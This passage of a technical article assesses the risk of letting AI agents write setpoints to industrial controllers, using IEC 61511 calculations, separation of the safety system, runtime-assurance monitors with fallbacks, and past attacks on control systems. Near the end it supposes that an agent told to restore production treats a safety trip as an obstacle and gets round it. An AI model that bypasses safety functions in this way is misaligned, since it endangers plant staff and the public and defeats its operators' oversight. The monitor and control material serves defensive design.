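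The two scales agree when there is one demand every 10,000 hours, or a little over a year. At that rate, a function with a PFDavg of 0.01 fails on an average of one demand in a hundred, which gives 10⁻⁶ accidents an hour. On their respective scales, 0.01 and 10⁻⁶ both mark the boundary between SIL 1 and SIL 2.

IEC 61511 divides the modes slightly differently, into demand and continuous, and IEC gives targets in failures per hour for both. But the same physical reasoning applies, and HSE also uses a threshold of once a year.

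### What an ordinary control system may claim

An agent that writes to a controller works through the basic process control system, and IEC 61511 limits how much safety a team may attribute to that system. One limit covers accidents that the control system causes. Under clause 8.2.2, as Kenexis quotes it, the average frequency of the system's dangerous failures "shall not be assumed to be less than" 10⁻⁵ per hour. That is one failure in about 11 years, which most companies round to 0.1 a year, the figure used in the reactor calculation.

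Ed Marszal, the president of Kenexis, who has worked on the related committee of the International Society of Automation since 1994, says the clause probably attracts more complaints than any other in the standard. He agrees that the figure is pessimistic for hardware, since it implies ten failures a year in even a small plant with 100 control loops. He defends it partly because people can change ordinary control loops without a formal procedure, for example by leaving one in manual. The figure is also the highest failure rate that SIL 1 allows, so anyone who claims a lower rate is claiming to have a safety-grade controller and has to design, test and maintain it as one.

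The other limit is on how much protection a team can credit to the ordinary control system. Kenexis quotes clause 9.3.2, which caps the risk reduction from a protection layer in that system at a factor of 10, equivalent to a failure probability of 0.1. Clause 9.3.4 allows a team to count at most two such layers if the trouble started outside the control system, and only one if the control system caused it.

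Marszal's example is a furnace that heats liquid flowing through tubes, which can melt if the flow stops. The control system might raise an alarm for the operator and turn the flame down to a minimum. The team may count both responses if a pump fails, but only one if the flow control loop fails. In that case, they can't count the flame response if it depends on the sensor that has just failed.

Both limits come from the 2016 edition of Part 1, which is still current. IEC (2026) lists an issue of the whole series dated 13 February 2026, but this bundles existing documents, including the 2016 text of Part 1 and a 2017 amendment. The general standard, IEC 61508, is being revised. Voting on the third edition of its Part 5, which describes methods for choosing a SIL, closed on 13 November 2026 (IEC, 2026). The 61508 Association expects the new edition of the standard in early 2027 (*Standards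 Development*), so owners should check the details again then.

Applying these limits to an agent takes interpretation, because the 2016 text predates agents of this kind. Assuming that the 0.1 a year already covers the agent's mistakes is too generous, because the clause sets the lowest rate that a team may assume, and the true rate may be higher. Marszal justifies the figure partly by careless changes to control loops, but an allowance for an engineer who occasionally leaves a loop in manual doesn't cover an agent that makes thousands of writes a year.

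*Basic Process Control System*, a definition from the industrial equipment users' association EEMUA, describes such a system as one that responds to signals from the process, other programmable systems and operators. On this definition the agent is a source of inputs, much like an operator, and its errors need their own line in the list of causes. It is safer to count only one control-system layer as protection against a bad write, and only if the agent can't change that layer. Two layers could count if the write were treated as starting outside the control system, but it takes effect in the same PLC that would run both layers, and an agent that can reach a setpoint may also be able to reach an alarm limit.

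By Marszal's reasoning, an owner who claims that an agent's errors cause demands less than once every 11 years is claiming SIL 1 performance for the agent. Owners may not assume this about a simple temperature loop, so it would be odd to let them assume it about a language model.

### Adding the agent to the reactor

Chambers's method for estimating how often people make errors also suits an agent. He estimates the chance of an error each time somebody does a task and multiplies it by the number of times they do the task each year. If operators open the valves to the wrong tank 1 time in 200 and fill a tank 50 times a year, he expects 0.25 such errors a year.

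Suppose, again for illustration, that the agent on the reactor changes the temperature setpoint 20 times a day, or 7,300 times a year, and that 1 in 10,000 of these changes causes a demand on the safety function.

Demands caused by the agent: 7,300 × 0.0001 = 0.73 a year

Demands from all causes: 0.73 + 0.1 = 0.83 a year

Accidents: 0.83 × 0.005 × 0.01 = 0.0000415 a year

The reactor now has about 42 accidents in a million years, roughly four times its target. This agent is 50 times more reliable per action than Chambers's operators, but it causes almost three times as many initiating events because it acts 146 times as often. Comparing an agent's error rate with a person's can therefore be misleading unless you include how often each acts. A full study would subtract the operator errors that the agent replaces, which this simple example leaves out.

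The Energy Institute's procedure includes a sensitivity analysis, in which the team repeats the calculation with different values for the uncertain inputs. The agent's error rate is the obvious input to vary.

| Writes that cause a demand | Demands a year, all causes | Accidents in a million years | What the safety function would need |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 5 | PFDavg of 0.01 |
| 1.4 in 100,000 | 0.2 | 10 | PFDavg of 0.005 |
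| 1 in 10,000 | 0.83 | 42 | PFDavg of 0.0012 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 7.4 | About 100, by the high-demand method | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ dangerous failures per hour |

With these two layers, the reactor can tolerate 0.00001 ÷ (0.005 × 0.01) = 0.2 demands a year. The control loop uses half of that, which leaves 0.1 a year for the agent, or one bad write in ten years. The agent makes 73,000 writes in that time, which gives the figure of 1.4 in 100,000. One demand in ten years is also about the lowest rate that a team may assume for an ordinary control loop, so a reactor with less protection to spare would need an agent with a lower rate than that.

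At 1 in 10,000, the owner can meet the target again in several ways. A PFDavg of 0.0012 is still just within SIL 2, and by the simple formula above, the engineers could reach it by testing slightly more often than every three months. HSE's stricter rule of thumb sets the interval at about a tenth of the average time between demands, which here means a test every six weeks. Each test takes staff time and may interrupt production or require a bypass, so the agent's benefit has to justify the testing as well.

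Reducing the number of writes works just as well as reducing the error rate. At an error rate of 1 in 10,000, the reactor can tolerate 1,000 writes a year, or fewer than three a day. The constrained agent described earlier could write once every ten minutes, or 52,560 times a year. At the same error rate, that would produce more than five demands on the protection a year, so a write limit that looks cautious to a control engineer may still allow far too many.

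The owner could also add a check in the control system, such as PLC logic that opens the cooling valve fully at a fixed temperature, whatever the setpoint. HSE recommends that control systems prevent or verify operator commands that might cause a demand, and an agent's commands should be controlled at least as strictly. If the agent can't alter the check, and the check meets the other conditions for a protection layer, the owner may claim that it cuts demands from bad writes by a factor of 10. The agent's share then falls to 0.073 demands a year, and the reactor is within its target at about 8.7 accidents in a million years.

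Because that claim is capped, the same check would only bring the reactor back to 0.83 demands a year and 42 accidents in a million years if 1 write in 1,000 were bad. Moving the check to a separate device doesn't automatically justify a larger claim. In Chambers's example, an automatic trip that is independent of the tank's level gauge still counts for only a factor of 10, because it doesn't conform to IEC 61511.

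At 1 in 1,000 and without such a check, the agent causes 7.3 demands a year, and the low-demand method no longer applies. The safety function fails once in a century, and the next demand reveals the failure, typically within a couple of months. Only the relief valve can then prevent an accident, so the accident frequency is about 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001 a year, ten times the tolerable frequency. This assumes that staff repair the safety function as soon as the relief valve has opened. Multiplying as before would give 370 accidents in a million years, which is an overestimate because it counts several accidents for one hidden failure.

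On the high-demand scale, the same equipment has 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ dangerous failures per hour and drops from SIL 2 to SIL 1. To meet the target, it would have to fail a tenth as often. More frequent tests would help much less than before, so the engineers would probably have to redesign it, for instance by adding a second shut-off valve.

### What the arithmetic leaves out

Nobody has a settled error rate for an agent. For valves and sensors, engineers can use operating records and industry databases, and for human tasks they have established techniques for estimating error rates. HSE's guidance, which is much older than today's language models, already describes a learning system that directly controls a process as novel and calls for an adequate assessment of the risks.

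In the experiment by Hofmann and colleagues, models changed something wrongly in 14 of 250 attempts, or 5.6%, which is about 4,000 times the tolerable 1.4 in 100,000. This comparison is not a forecast, because the models date from 2025 and most wrong setpoints would never cause a demand. But even if a current model made a hundredth as many errors, the reactor would meet its target only if no more than about 1 in 40 of the wrong writes caused a demand.

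The rate in the calculation is thus the product of the chance that a write is wrong and the chance that a wrong write causes a demand. The owner has more control over the second. A narrow setpoint range, for instance, makes a demand much less likely. The chance of a wrong write may change whenever a vendor replaces the model, and showing that it is low enough takes a very large number of trials. The results of those trials also no longer apply once an attacker controls the agent, since every write may then be wrong.

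The calculation assumes that bad writes occur one at a time and at random, but they may cluster. NTNU's notes define a systematic failure as one that has a definite cause and persists until somebody changes the design, the procedure or the documentation. Many of an agent's errors are probably closer to this than to random failures from wear. If the agent misreads a maintenance document, it may send the same wrong setpoint every time it reads that document.

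Clustering doesn't by itself raise the average accident frequency. A working safety function will probably stop all ten writes in a bad week, and if it has failed, the ten writes can still burst the vessel only once. Clusters are dangerous when they coincide with weak protection. The agent might misjudge the cooling in the hot weeks when the reactor has the least margin, or change several loops at once and create a combination that nobody studied. An owner who runs ten reactors with one model might also see the same error on all ten. A year of clean operation is weak evidence of how the agent will perform in conditions that have not yet occurred.

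The relief valve's 0.01 is also uncertain. If the agent's bad writes produced a faster reaction than the valve could handle, as happened for other reasons at Louisville, the analysis could give the valve no credit against them. The agent alone would then cause 0.73 × 0.005 = 0.00365 accidents a year, or about one burst vessel every 270 years. To meet the target, the instruments alone would have to reduce that frequency by a factor of more than 70,000.

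IEC 61511 has special requirements for cases like this. According to a Kenexis article on plants protected only by instruments, they apply once the instruments have to reduce risk by a factor of 10,000 or more. The team must first look again for a safer process design or for protection that doesn't rely on instruments. It must also reconsider which failures the instruments could share. Only as a last resort may it keep the design and calculate the effect of those failures in detail. For the example reactor, the cheapest solution is probably to narrow the agent's permitted setpoints until none can produce a reaction that the relief valve can't handle.

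## Keeping the safety layer independent of the agent

The reactor calculation assumes that the layers fail independently of each other and of whatever caused the upset. An agent with write access can violate that assumption, because the same agent can cause a demand and weaken the protection that should respond to it. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, meaning one event that disables several things. It usually spreads through something the systems share, so the owner has to find out what the agent and the SIS have in common.

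### What has to be separate

IEC allows the SIS and an ordinary control system to share some parts and exchange operating data, but the SIS must be separate enough to stay as reliable as its design assumes. The two may not share a device whose failure could both create a demand on the safety function and disable it, unless an analysis shows that the overall risk is acceptable. For a computer that runs both safety and ordinary functions, the older edition, IEC (2003), also requires that programming access to the ordinary functions cannot cause a dangerous failure of the safety functions, which is a good test to apply to an agent.

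| Part | What can go wrong if both systems share it | Separation on the example reactor |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | One bad calibration hides the upset from both | The safety function has its own pressure sensor, with remote changes blocked |
| Logic | A faulty control program stops the safety logic too | The logic solver is a separate computer from the PLC |
| Final valve | The valve that sticks open is the one that should close | The safety function closes its own shut-off valve |
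| Power and air | One lost supply disables several functions | A spring closes the shut-off valve when power or air fails |
| Network | A command meant for the PLC can reach the logic solver | Data leaves the SIS, and no route leads in |
| Engineering workstation | Anyone who can load a control program can load safety logic | The SIS has its own workstation, which staff disconnect after use |
| Staff permissions | One account can change both a setpoint and the trip behind it | Different people hold the two sets of rights, and the agent has no rights on the SIS |

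HSE also lists cables, and it expects owners who use the same maintenance staff and procedures for both systems to explain how the systems stay independent.

Many plants do not keep their control and safety systems fully independent. The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) describes four arrangements. Air-gapped systems share nothing, and interfaced systems are joined by a simple data link. Integrated systems have separate logic solvers but share a network and often an engineering workstation. Common systems run control and safety in the same logic solver. The association found that integrated systems were increasingly prevalent, while systems with a shared logic solver were still rare.

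The shared workstation deserves the most attention before an agent is deployed. It normally has access protection to prevent accidental changes to the SIS, but an agent using an engineer's login may already be past that protection. The Triton attack on a safety system, covered in the next section, shows that attackers are interested in the same route.

### How an agent can weaken protection it never touches

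An agent with no access to the safety instrumented system (SIS) can still make it less effective, for example by changing alarm limits. HSE's typical figure is that operators fail to respond correctly to 1 alarm in 10. If the agent sets the reactor's alarm limit too high for the alarm to sound, up to ten times as many upsets can reach the safety function.

Technicians bypass the safety function to test it, and an agent that manages the work orders might close the job while the bypass is still on. Just 44 hours of bypass a year doubles the function's average failure probability, from 0.005 to 0.01. The 2003 edition calls for key locks or passwords on bypass switches, and for an alarm or a procedure that alerts the operator to any bypass. An agent with authority over alarms could silence that alarm too. The same edition also warns that if staff select bypasses in the control system and send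 them to the SIS, the control system becomes safety-related.

If the PLC and a safety function share a sensor, one bad write can both create a hazard and keep the safety function from responding to it. Suppose the owner has them share a temperature sensor to save money, and the agent tries to correct the sensor but shifts its readings by 10 °C in the wrong direction. At a true 95 °C, both systems now read 85 °C, so the PLC supplies too little cooling and the safety function does not act. Separate sensors would give different readings, and HSE recommends comparing them for this reason.

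The agent's advice is harder to control because people with the proper permissions carry it out. A technician might ask the agent to draft a test procedure or suggest a trip limit. If the agent has taken the vessel's pressure rating from the wrong document, it may use the same wrong figure for both the operating range and the trip limit. The 61508 Association prefers separate teams, documents and test procedures for control and safety, but consulting the same model makes the teams less separate. It is safer to keep the agent out of work on the safety logic. Otherwise, someone should check its advice against the original documents.

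An agent planning maintenance might schedule the tests of the safety function and the relief valve for the same day to avoid an extra shutdown. IEC warns that testing layers together reduces their combined protection, even when they are of different kinds. Each layer is most likely to have failed just before its test, and a shared test date makes those periods coincide. If both failure probabilities grow steadily from one yearly test to the next, the probability that both layers have failed is on average a third higher than the product of their average failure probabilities. The reactor's accident rate would then rise from 5 to about 6.7 in a million years.

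### What a small overlap costs

Suppose, for illustration, that 2% of the agent's bad writes also disable the safety function, whose PFDavg is 0.005. For the demands that bad writes cause, the failure probability is:

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.005 = 0.0249

That is about 0.025, five times worse than before. The next table shows the effect on the reactor when the agent causes 0.1 demands a year, the maximum allowed in the earlier calculation. The control loop causes another 0.1 demands a year, which the overlap doesn't affect.

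| Bad writes that also disable the safety function | Its failure probability for the agent's demands | Accidents in a million years, all causes |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.005 | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.006 | 11 |
| 0.5% | 0.010 | 15 |
| 2% | 0.025 | 30 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 110 |

Buying a better safety function barely helps. With a PFDavg ten times lower, 0.0005, the overall probability of failure on demand in the 2% case is still about 0.0205, because the agent can disable the better function just as easily. Meeting the target of 10 with a 2% overlap would require the agent to cause no more than one demand every 50 years, instead of one every ten.

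The owner also cannot measure an overlap this small. An acceptable agent causes a demand on the safety function once in ten years, so the plant would close long before anyone had counted enough demands to estimate the overlap. The owner has to argue from the design that the overlap is negligible, by showing that the agent has no path to anything the safety function needs.

### An untrusted controller with a trusted fallback

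Separating the safety layer from the agent protects the safety function but doesn't reduce how often the plant needs it. Runtime assurance can reduce that by letting an unverified controller act only while a simple, verified monitor can still hand the plant over to a verified fallback.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) begins with an F-16 whose student pilot passed out in a hard turn in May 2016. The aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. An automatic system then levelled the wings and pulled up, recovering the aircraft less than 3,000 feet above the ground. The pilot was the unverified controller in this case, and the recovery didn't depend on why the pilot had stopped flying. For the same reason, engineers don't have to verify the monitor again whenever a vendor replaces the agent's model. Hobbs and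 colleagues caution, however, that runtime assurance is no substitute for some confidence in the controller itself.

The best-known design, the Simplex architecture, has an advanced controller (here the agent), a baseline controller as the fallback, and a decision module that switches between them. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the fallback can be much less capable than the agent, since it only has to keep the plant safe.

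The decision module must act before the plant reaches its limit. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a car two feet from a wall at 100 miles an hour. The car is still in an allowed state because it hasn't hit anything, but it isn't safe, because no brake can stop it in time. A reactor with a limit of 95 °C is in the same position if it is at 94 °C and heating fast. The safe envelope contains only the states from which the fallback can keep the plant within its limits from then on.

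In classic Simplex, engineers must prove in advance that the baseline controller is safe. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021), in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*, note that a standard calculation does this for linear systems, but that no direct method exists for nonlinear ones. The reactor, with its roughly exponential reaction rate, is nonlinear. Their version removes the need for the proof by checking each plan as the plant runs. On the reactor it could work like this:

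1. The agent proposes a setpoint of 82 °C.
2. The baseline controller, which nobody has verified, extends this into a plan: hold 82 °C for ten minutes, then go back to 80 °C and stay there.
3. The decision module simulates the whole plan, allowing for disturbances such as warmer cooling water.
4. If the reactor stays within its limits throughout and afterwards, the module stores the plan and carries out its first step. If the plan fails the check, or the simulation takes too long, the module continues with the plan it stored last time.

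If the agent next proposes 95 °C, the simulation fails and the reactor returns to 80 °C under the stored plan. Every command comes from a stored plan, and the module replaces one safe plan only with another, so if the first plan is safe, the plant stays safe whatever the two controllers propose. This proof would also hold for a module that rejected everything, so Mehmood and colleagues also prove that an agent whose commands always leave a safe way back keeps full control if the other two parts work ideally. In their simulation of 15 F-16s crossing a circle, two aircraft collided when neural networks flew them alone, but with the architecture added, all the aircraft stayed 1,500 feet apart.

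ISO/IEC TR 5469, an international technical report that the Bureau of Indian Standards adopted unchanged as *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024), covers the same topic in clause 10.2. Its options include a conventional backup with a monitor that switches to it, and a supervision function that keeps the AI within a safe envelope. Fixed limits on the AI's output are easy to build, but tight ones make the system behave like the limiter, which cancels the benefit of the AI. Fixed limits also work poorly for processes with inertia, because the danger depends on the plant's state, which responds to commands only after a delay. The clause instead suggests calculating limits from the plant's state and having conventional control take over near those limits.

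Clause 10.2 also discusses redundancy, in which several learned models check or outvote each other. *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) cautions that ordinary redundancy is still vulnerable to correlated faults in learned components. A second language model is a weak monitor for the first because both may misread the same ambiguous document.

*Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls it an open question how to adapt these methods to language model agents, whose failures come from faulty reasoning and ignored protocols. This is less of an obstacle for setpoints, because the monitor measures the temperature and doesn't need to evaluate the agent's reasoning. It is a serious obstacle for writes that leave the temperature unchanged. A monitor that measures only the reactor's state won't detect a changed alarm limit or a bypass left on by mistake, so protection against those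 writes still depends on separation and permissions.

### When the monitor has to take over

Suppose the reactor's SIS has a second safety function, which closes the feed at 95 °C using its own temperature sensor. The owner wants the fallback to act early enough to avoid that trip. The temperature is rising by 2 °C a minute, and the monitor and fallback need three minutes to detect the problem and act. The temperature then rises another 4 °C because the jacket takes time to cool the tank.

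latest handover = 95 − (2 × 3) − 4 = 85 °C

If the agent wrongly sends a setpoint of 95 °C, the cooling valve is still fully closed when the reactor reaches 85 °C. That temperature is 5 degrees above the usual setpoint and 5 below the alarm, so nothing looks badly wrong. A fallback that restores the setpoint to 80 °C at this stage immediately opens the valve to 65%.

This threshold is right only for this rate of rise. At 3 °C a minute, handover must happen by 82 °C, the top of the agent's permitted range. At 4 °C a minute, it must happen by 79 °C, which is below the normal operating temperature. The engineers can adjust the threshold to the measured rate or shorten the response. If the response takes one minute instead of three, handover can wait until 89 °C at the original rate. If the sensor may read 2 °C low, the engineers must also subtract 2 °C from the threshold.

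They must also decide when the agent gets control back. If it returns as soon as the temperature drops below the threshold, control may switch back and forth rapidly, which Hobbs and colleagues warn can wear out valves and other actuators. A latched design leaves the fallback in charge until a separate condition is met, such as an operator finding the cause. Latching is probably better for a reactor, where little is lost by running at 80 °C for an hour.

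If the monitor runs in the PLC, it is still part of the ordinary control system, and the owner can claim at most the factor of 10 described earlier. A mathematical proof of the monitor's logic does not cover the reliability of the hardware it runs on.

### What the guarantee depends on

The proof applies to a model of the plant, and Hobbs and colleagues warn that the guarantee no longer holds when the real plant deviates significantly from that model. A safety layer whose model of the T2 reactor included only the intended reaction would have approved plans that set off the second reaction. Engineers can allow for uncertainty by checking a range of plant behaviour, which makes the safe envelope smaller, but they can only include behaviour they have thought of.

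The monitor also needs trustworthy sensors. On the F-16, a failed navigation unit could make the system roll the aircraft upside down and pull it into the ground, so the system checks its inputs and does not act when a supporting part has failed. Not acting makes sense there because a pilot is usually awake to fly the aircraft. On the reactor, a monitor that loses its temperature reading should switch to a fallback that doesn't need the reading, such as closing the feed, rather than leave the agent in charge.

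Finally, the fallback has to work from every state the agent may enter. In August, with warm water and scale in the jacket, the overshoot might be 8 °C instead of 4. The agent would then have to hand over by 81 °C, so a permitted setpoint of 82 °C would already be outside the safe envelope. If the same model runs ten reactors and hands them all over at once, every fallback draws more cooling water from the same main, and a fallback that worked for one reactor may fail for ten. HSE expects owners to show by testing that reserves of such shared supplies are large enough.

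### Harm that a good safety layer does not prevent

When an upset was foreseen and the plant can stop safely, a well-separated safety function with a monitor in front of it largely limits the harm from an agent's error to a shutdown and some lost production. Many errors don't meet both conditions, so this protection only partly supports the argument for write access that the agent's errors are harmless.

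A safety layer only protects against hazards that somebody has identified. Claims Journal (2009) reports that T2 was making its 175th batch when the reactor exploded, and that the company had not recognised the runaway hazard despite near misses in earlier production. At Louisville, CSB found that managers had learned in 2012 how one of the site's other products could react, but that the site later lost much of its knowledge of such hazards. Unknown hazards threaten a plant with or without an agent, but an agent can add to the risk. Operators mostly repeat familiar recipes, while an agent told to save energy may try combinations that nobody has run. The owner can remove most of this extra risk by confining the agent to conditions that engineers have studied and the plant has already run. Experience alone isn't enough, since T2 had made 174 batches without recognising the hazard.

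Other errors cause harm without reaching a safety limit. If an agent changes the setpoint by 2 degrees 20 times a day, and each change moves the cooling valve by 10 percentage points, the valve makes 7,300 of these moves a year. IEC notes that a valve in frequent use can fail at a different rate from one that stands still, so the wear may also invalidate the figures in the safety calculation. The product can also be bad while the equipment runs normally. For example, a waterworks can add too little disinfectant while every pump and tank stays within its limits. Much of this harm is only financial, and the owner can control it by limiting the number of moves and testing the product before release. Where a bad product can injure people, as with drinking water, its quality needs its own protection layer.

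Stopping the plant carries risks too. Marszal of Kenexis explains that after a furnace trips, operators must purge the firebox and relight the burners, which can take so long that they have to restart a distillation column. Bayer CropScience's vessel exploded during a start-up. Frequent trips also tempt staff to disable the protection. One pilot told researchers studying the F-16 system that a single false pull-up would probably lead pilots to switch it off. Critics of agents can fairly call an agent unsafe if it keeps tripping the plant, even if every trip works.

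Much of this objection no longer applies if the fallback is milder. Some furnace operators delay the full trip and turn the flame down first, which avoids the purge and the relighting. This works only because the tubes usually take minutes or longer to fail. The owner should also count handovers and withdraw the agent's write access when the count exceeds an agreed limit, set well below the point where handovers become routine.

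The hardest cases are systems where shutting down is dangerous. On 28 April 2025, Spain and Portugal lost power. ECO News' *Without blaming anyone for the blackout, experts recommend improving monitoring* describes the blackout as Europe's most severe in over 20 years and the first caused by excessive voltage. No published finding attributes it to an AI agent. The expert panel identified three key events, all disconnections due to high voltage. According to the energy news service Enlit, generator disconnections were among the factors that led to rapid voltage increases and further disconnections. Disconnecting can protect one power station while making conditions worse for the rest. ENTSO-E (2026), the association of European grid operators that ran the investigation, concluded that local developments can affect the whole system.

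On a grid, the fallback usually has to keep the equipment running under conventional control with fixed settings. Engineers also have to study what happens when many units fall back at once. IEC requires something similar in process plants, where the specification for the safety instrumented system must identify states that are safe individually but dangerous when they occur together, such as several vessels venting to one flare. The owner can also reduce the danger by limiting how much of the grid any one model controls. If the engineers can't identify a state in which the whole network can safely remain, the agent has no fallback and should only give advice.

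## What past attacks on control systems show

Attackers have been sending harmful writes to industrial controllers since about 2009. Few plants have run with an agent, so the record of these attacks is the closest thing owners have to operating experience with bad writes. The comparison is limited because the attackers meant to do damage, but a controller responds to a command the same way whether a saboteur, an engineer or a language model sent it.

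The table lists the main public cases in which attackers reached controllers or the equipment behind them.

| Date | Target | Effect | Safeguard that failed | What limited the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2009–2010 | Uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran (Stuxnet) | Probably destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges | Isolation from the internet | Unclear, though most centrifuges survived |
| December 2015 | Three electricity distributors in Ukraine | About 225,000 customers lost power for up to six hours | Remote logins that needed only a password | Crews restored power by hand |
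| December 2016 | A transmission substation near Kyiv | Part of the city lost power for about an hour | The barrier between office and control networks | Manual restoration, and protective relays that kept working |
| 2017 | A refinery, reportedly in Saudi Arabia (Triton) | Two emergency shutdowns | Separation of the safety system | The safety controllers' own fault checks |
| November 2023 | US water utilities with Unitronics controllers | Attackers took over at least 75 devices across several sectors | Default passwords that nobody had changed | Manual operation |
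| January 2024 | District heating in Lviv, Ukraine | More than 600 apartment buildings lost heating, for almost two days | Separation between networks | Little, until engineers repaired the system |
| December 2025 | Wind farms, solar farms and two heat plants in Poland | The grid operator lost remote control of the farms, and a turbine stopped | Default passwords and an open mobile network | Local generation, security software and quick operators |
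| March–July 2026 | US water, energy and municipal sites | Flooding, lost water pressure and boil-water notices | Controllers exposed to the internet | Manual operation, where staff could manage it |
| October 2026 | Hundreds of French supermarkets | Refrigerators heated up to 50 °C | Remote access to refrigeration controllers | Staff threw the food away |

The evidence behind these rows is uneven. American prosecutors have charged six Russian military intelligence officers over the Ukrainian blackouts and an employee of a Russian research institute over Triton, but none of them has stood trial. No government has published an investigation of Stuxnet. The Institute for Science and International Security, a Washington research group, estimated the figure of 1,000 centrifuges from international inspectors' counts. The account of Lviv comes mainly from Dragos, an industrial security company.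 The Hacker News (2026) reports that Poland's national computer emergency team, CERT Polska, blames the attack there on a group linked to Russia's FSB security service, while Dragos and another security company, ESET, blame a different group with moderate confidence. That dispute matters little to an owner because it doesn't change which safeguards failed.

### Commands that the equipment was built to obey

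Controllers for refrigerated cabinets have a defrost function that periodically melts ice off the coils. On the night of 11 October 2026, attackers triggered it remotely across France. *Cyberattack disrupts refrigeration at hundreds of French supermarkets* (Martin, 2026) cites reports of about 300 affected Intermarché and Netto stores and fewer than 100 Coopérative U stores. Temperatures reached 50 °C for about six hours, according to *French cybersecurity authority warns attack may be ongoing* (Leicester and Corder, 2026), and Intermarché put its losses at tens of millions of euros in a single day. The harm came from the timing and duration of a routine operation, which a check on the command's form would not have caught.

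In the first Ukrainian blackout, the attackers logged in with stolen passwords, took over the operators' control screens and opened circuit breakers. The equipment carried out the commands because they were the same ones operators routinely send.

An agent with standing permission, which nobody has to renew for each write, already has what those attackers had to work for, a valid login and a list of functions that the controllers will carry out. The owner should therefore judge the permission by the worst use that anyone could make of it. On the example reactor, the constrained agent may set any temperature from 76 to 82 °C every ten minutes. An attacker who controlled that agent could switch between the two extremes 144 times a day, moving the cooling valve by 30 percentage points each time. That would wear out the valve and probably spoil the product, but with a clean jacket and cold water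 it should not cause a runaway. If the agent could also change operating modes and alarm limits, the attacker could stop the loop from responding and keep the alarm from sounding.

Attackers choose the most damaging command and the worst moment, and they can keep trying until it works. An agent's typical error is a single wrong value at an arbitrary time, and most such values do no harm. Past attacks therefore overstate the damage to expect from one bad write, and they are not evidence of how often an agent will send one. Timing still matters for errors. The French attack came in the early hours of a Monday, when few people would have been in the shops to notice, and an agent with standing permission could send a wrong value at the same hour. An owner could let that permission lapse whenever nobody is on shift.

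One well-known incident, at a water treatment plant in Oldsmar, Florida, may not have been an attack. In February 2021 the county sheriff announced that an intruder had raised the setpoint for sodium hydroxide, a caustic chemical used to treat water, from 100 to 11,100 parts per million. An operator saw the change and reversed it at once. Two years later the former city manager said that an employee had probably made a mistake, and the FBI said it had been unable to confirm a targeted intrusion. The incident is therefore poor evidence about attackers, but it is still useful for deciding how to limit an agent, because a controller that rejected any value above a few hundred parts per million would have blocked the change whether it came from an intruder, a careless employee or a language model.

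### Displays that looked normal

Stuxnet changed the speed of the centrifuges while the operators' screens showed readings recorded during normal operation. In the Lviv attack, the heating controllers reported inaccurate measurements, and the system stopped heating the water properly.

*Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), a joint advisory from the FBI and six other agencies, reports that attackers altered controller programs and falsified the data on operators' screens. "Operators see normal displays," Kurt Gaudette of Dragos told reporters, as quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Several states report cyberattacks as spy agencies suspect Iran is targeting water* (2026). The advisory says the changes disabled shutdown and alarm logic, so a process could become unsafe without warning. At one site, the altered program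 still did its normal work but overrode the instructions that kept the process within safe limits. CISA (2026) says the campaign caused operational disruption and financial loss.

An agent that works from the same data as the operators will be deceived along with them, and it can then do harm with writes that seem sensible. Suppose an attacker, without touching the PLC, falsifies the historian so that it shows 80 °C while the reactor is at 88 °C. The PLC still reads the true temperature and holds the cooling valve at 80% open. The agent raises the setpoint to 82 °C to save water, which closes the valve to 70% when the reactor needs more cooling. A person at the plant can also check a gauge on the vessel or hear an unusual noise, but the agent usually has only the data it is connected to.

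Operators may also read the agent's summaries instead of the screens, and a wrong summary would then hide a process upset about as well as a falsified screen would. For example, an agent that lost a minus sign might report that it had lowered the setpoint when it had raised it.

Comparing a mistaken agent to Stuxnet is too harsh, because Stuxnet systematically falsified readings so that nobody would look further. A mistaken agent normally leaves the instruments alone, so an operator who checks the screen will see the true readings. The owner can protect against both mistakes and deliberate falsification by keeping at least one measurement that neither the agent nor anything on its network can alter, and by having staff compare it with the screen on a fixed schedule.

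### Safety systems within reach

Of the past attacks, Triton bears most directly on the independence of the safety layer. According to the American indictment, the attackers installed malicious software on the refinery's safety instrumented system between May and September 2017. They designed it to let the plant run unsafely while appearing normal. The software instead caused a fault, and the safety controllers shut the refinery down twice.

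Two safeguards had already failed. The attackers could reach the safety system over a network, and Schneider Electric, which made the controllers, said that a physical key on them was set to allow program changes. The last safeguard, the controllers' checks on their own program, worked only because the attackers had made a mistake. With better software, they might have left the refinery running without protection, and nobody would have known until the safety system was tested or needed.

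In the reactor calculation, 1 in 20,000 random cooling failures bursts the vessel when both the safety function and the relief valve are in service. If an attacker disables the safety function before causing the upset, only the relief valve is left, and 1 in 100 upsets bursts the vessel.

Attackers have targeted protective equipment in at least one case besides Triton. In a 2019 reanalysis of the second Ukrainian blackout, Dragos concluded that the attackers had also tried to disable protective relays, which disconnect power equipment before a fault can damage it. If they had succeeded, crews restoring power by hand might have damaged the equipment. In the American campaign of 2026, the lost shutdown logic was part of the program in the ordinary controllers, so attackers who could change that program could also change the shutdown logic.

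An agent's owner could recreate the conditions at the refinery without any attacker. An agent that uses an engineer's login on a shared workstation may have a network path to the safety system, and if it has to load programs, somebody has to leave the key in the position that allows this. The FBI's *Malicious Cyber Actors Targeting Water and Wastewater Sector Internet-Facing Programmable Logic Controllers* (2026), a public notice issued with the US Environmental Protection Agency, advises owners to keep such switches in the run position, moving them only for an update and switching back immediately. Staff should also check the program before locking it in, because the run position protects a bad program as well as a good one. An agent that changes only setpoints can usually work with the key in that position. Leaving the key turned so that an agent can load programs removes the safeguard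 against everyone else as well.

An agent is unlikely to disable a safety function in order to hurt people, but one ordered to restore production might treat a trip as an obstacle and look for a way around it. Staff at Bayer CropScience also meant no harm when they overrode the interlock that was delaying their start-up. The safety function would still end up disabled, as it would in a deliberate attack. Keeping the agent off the safety system's network prevents this without anyone having to predict what the agent will do.

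### What manual operation saved

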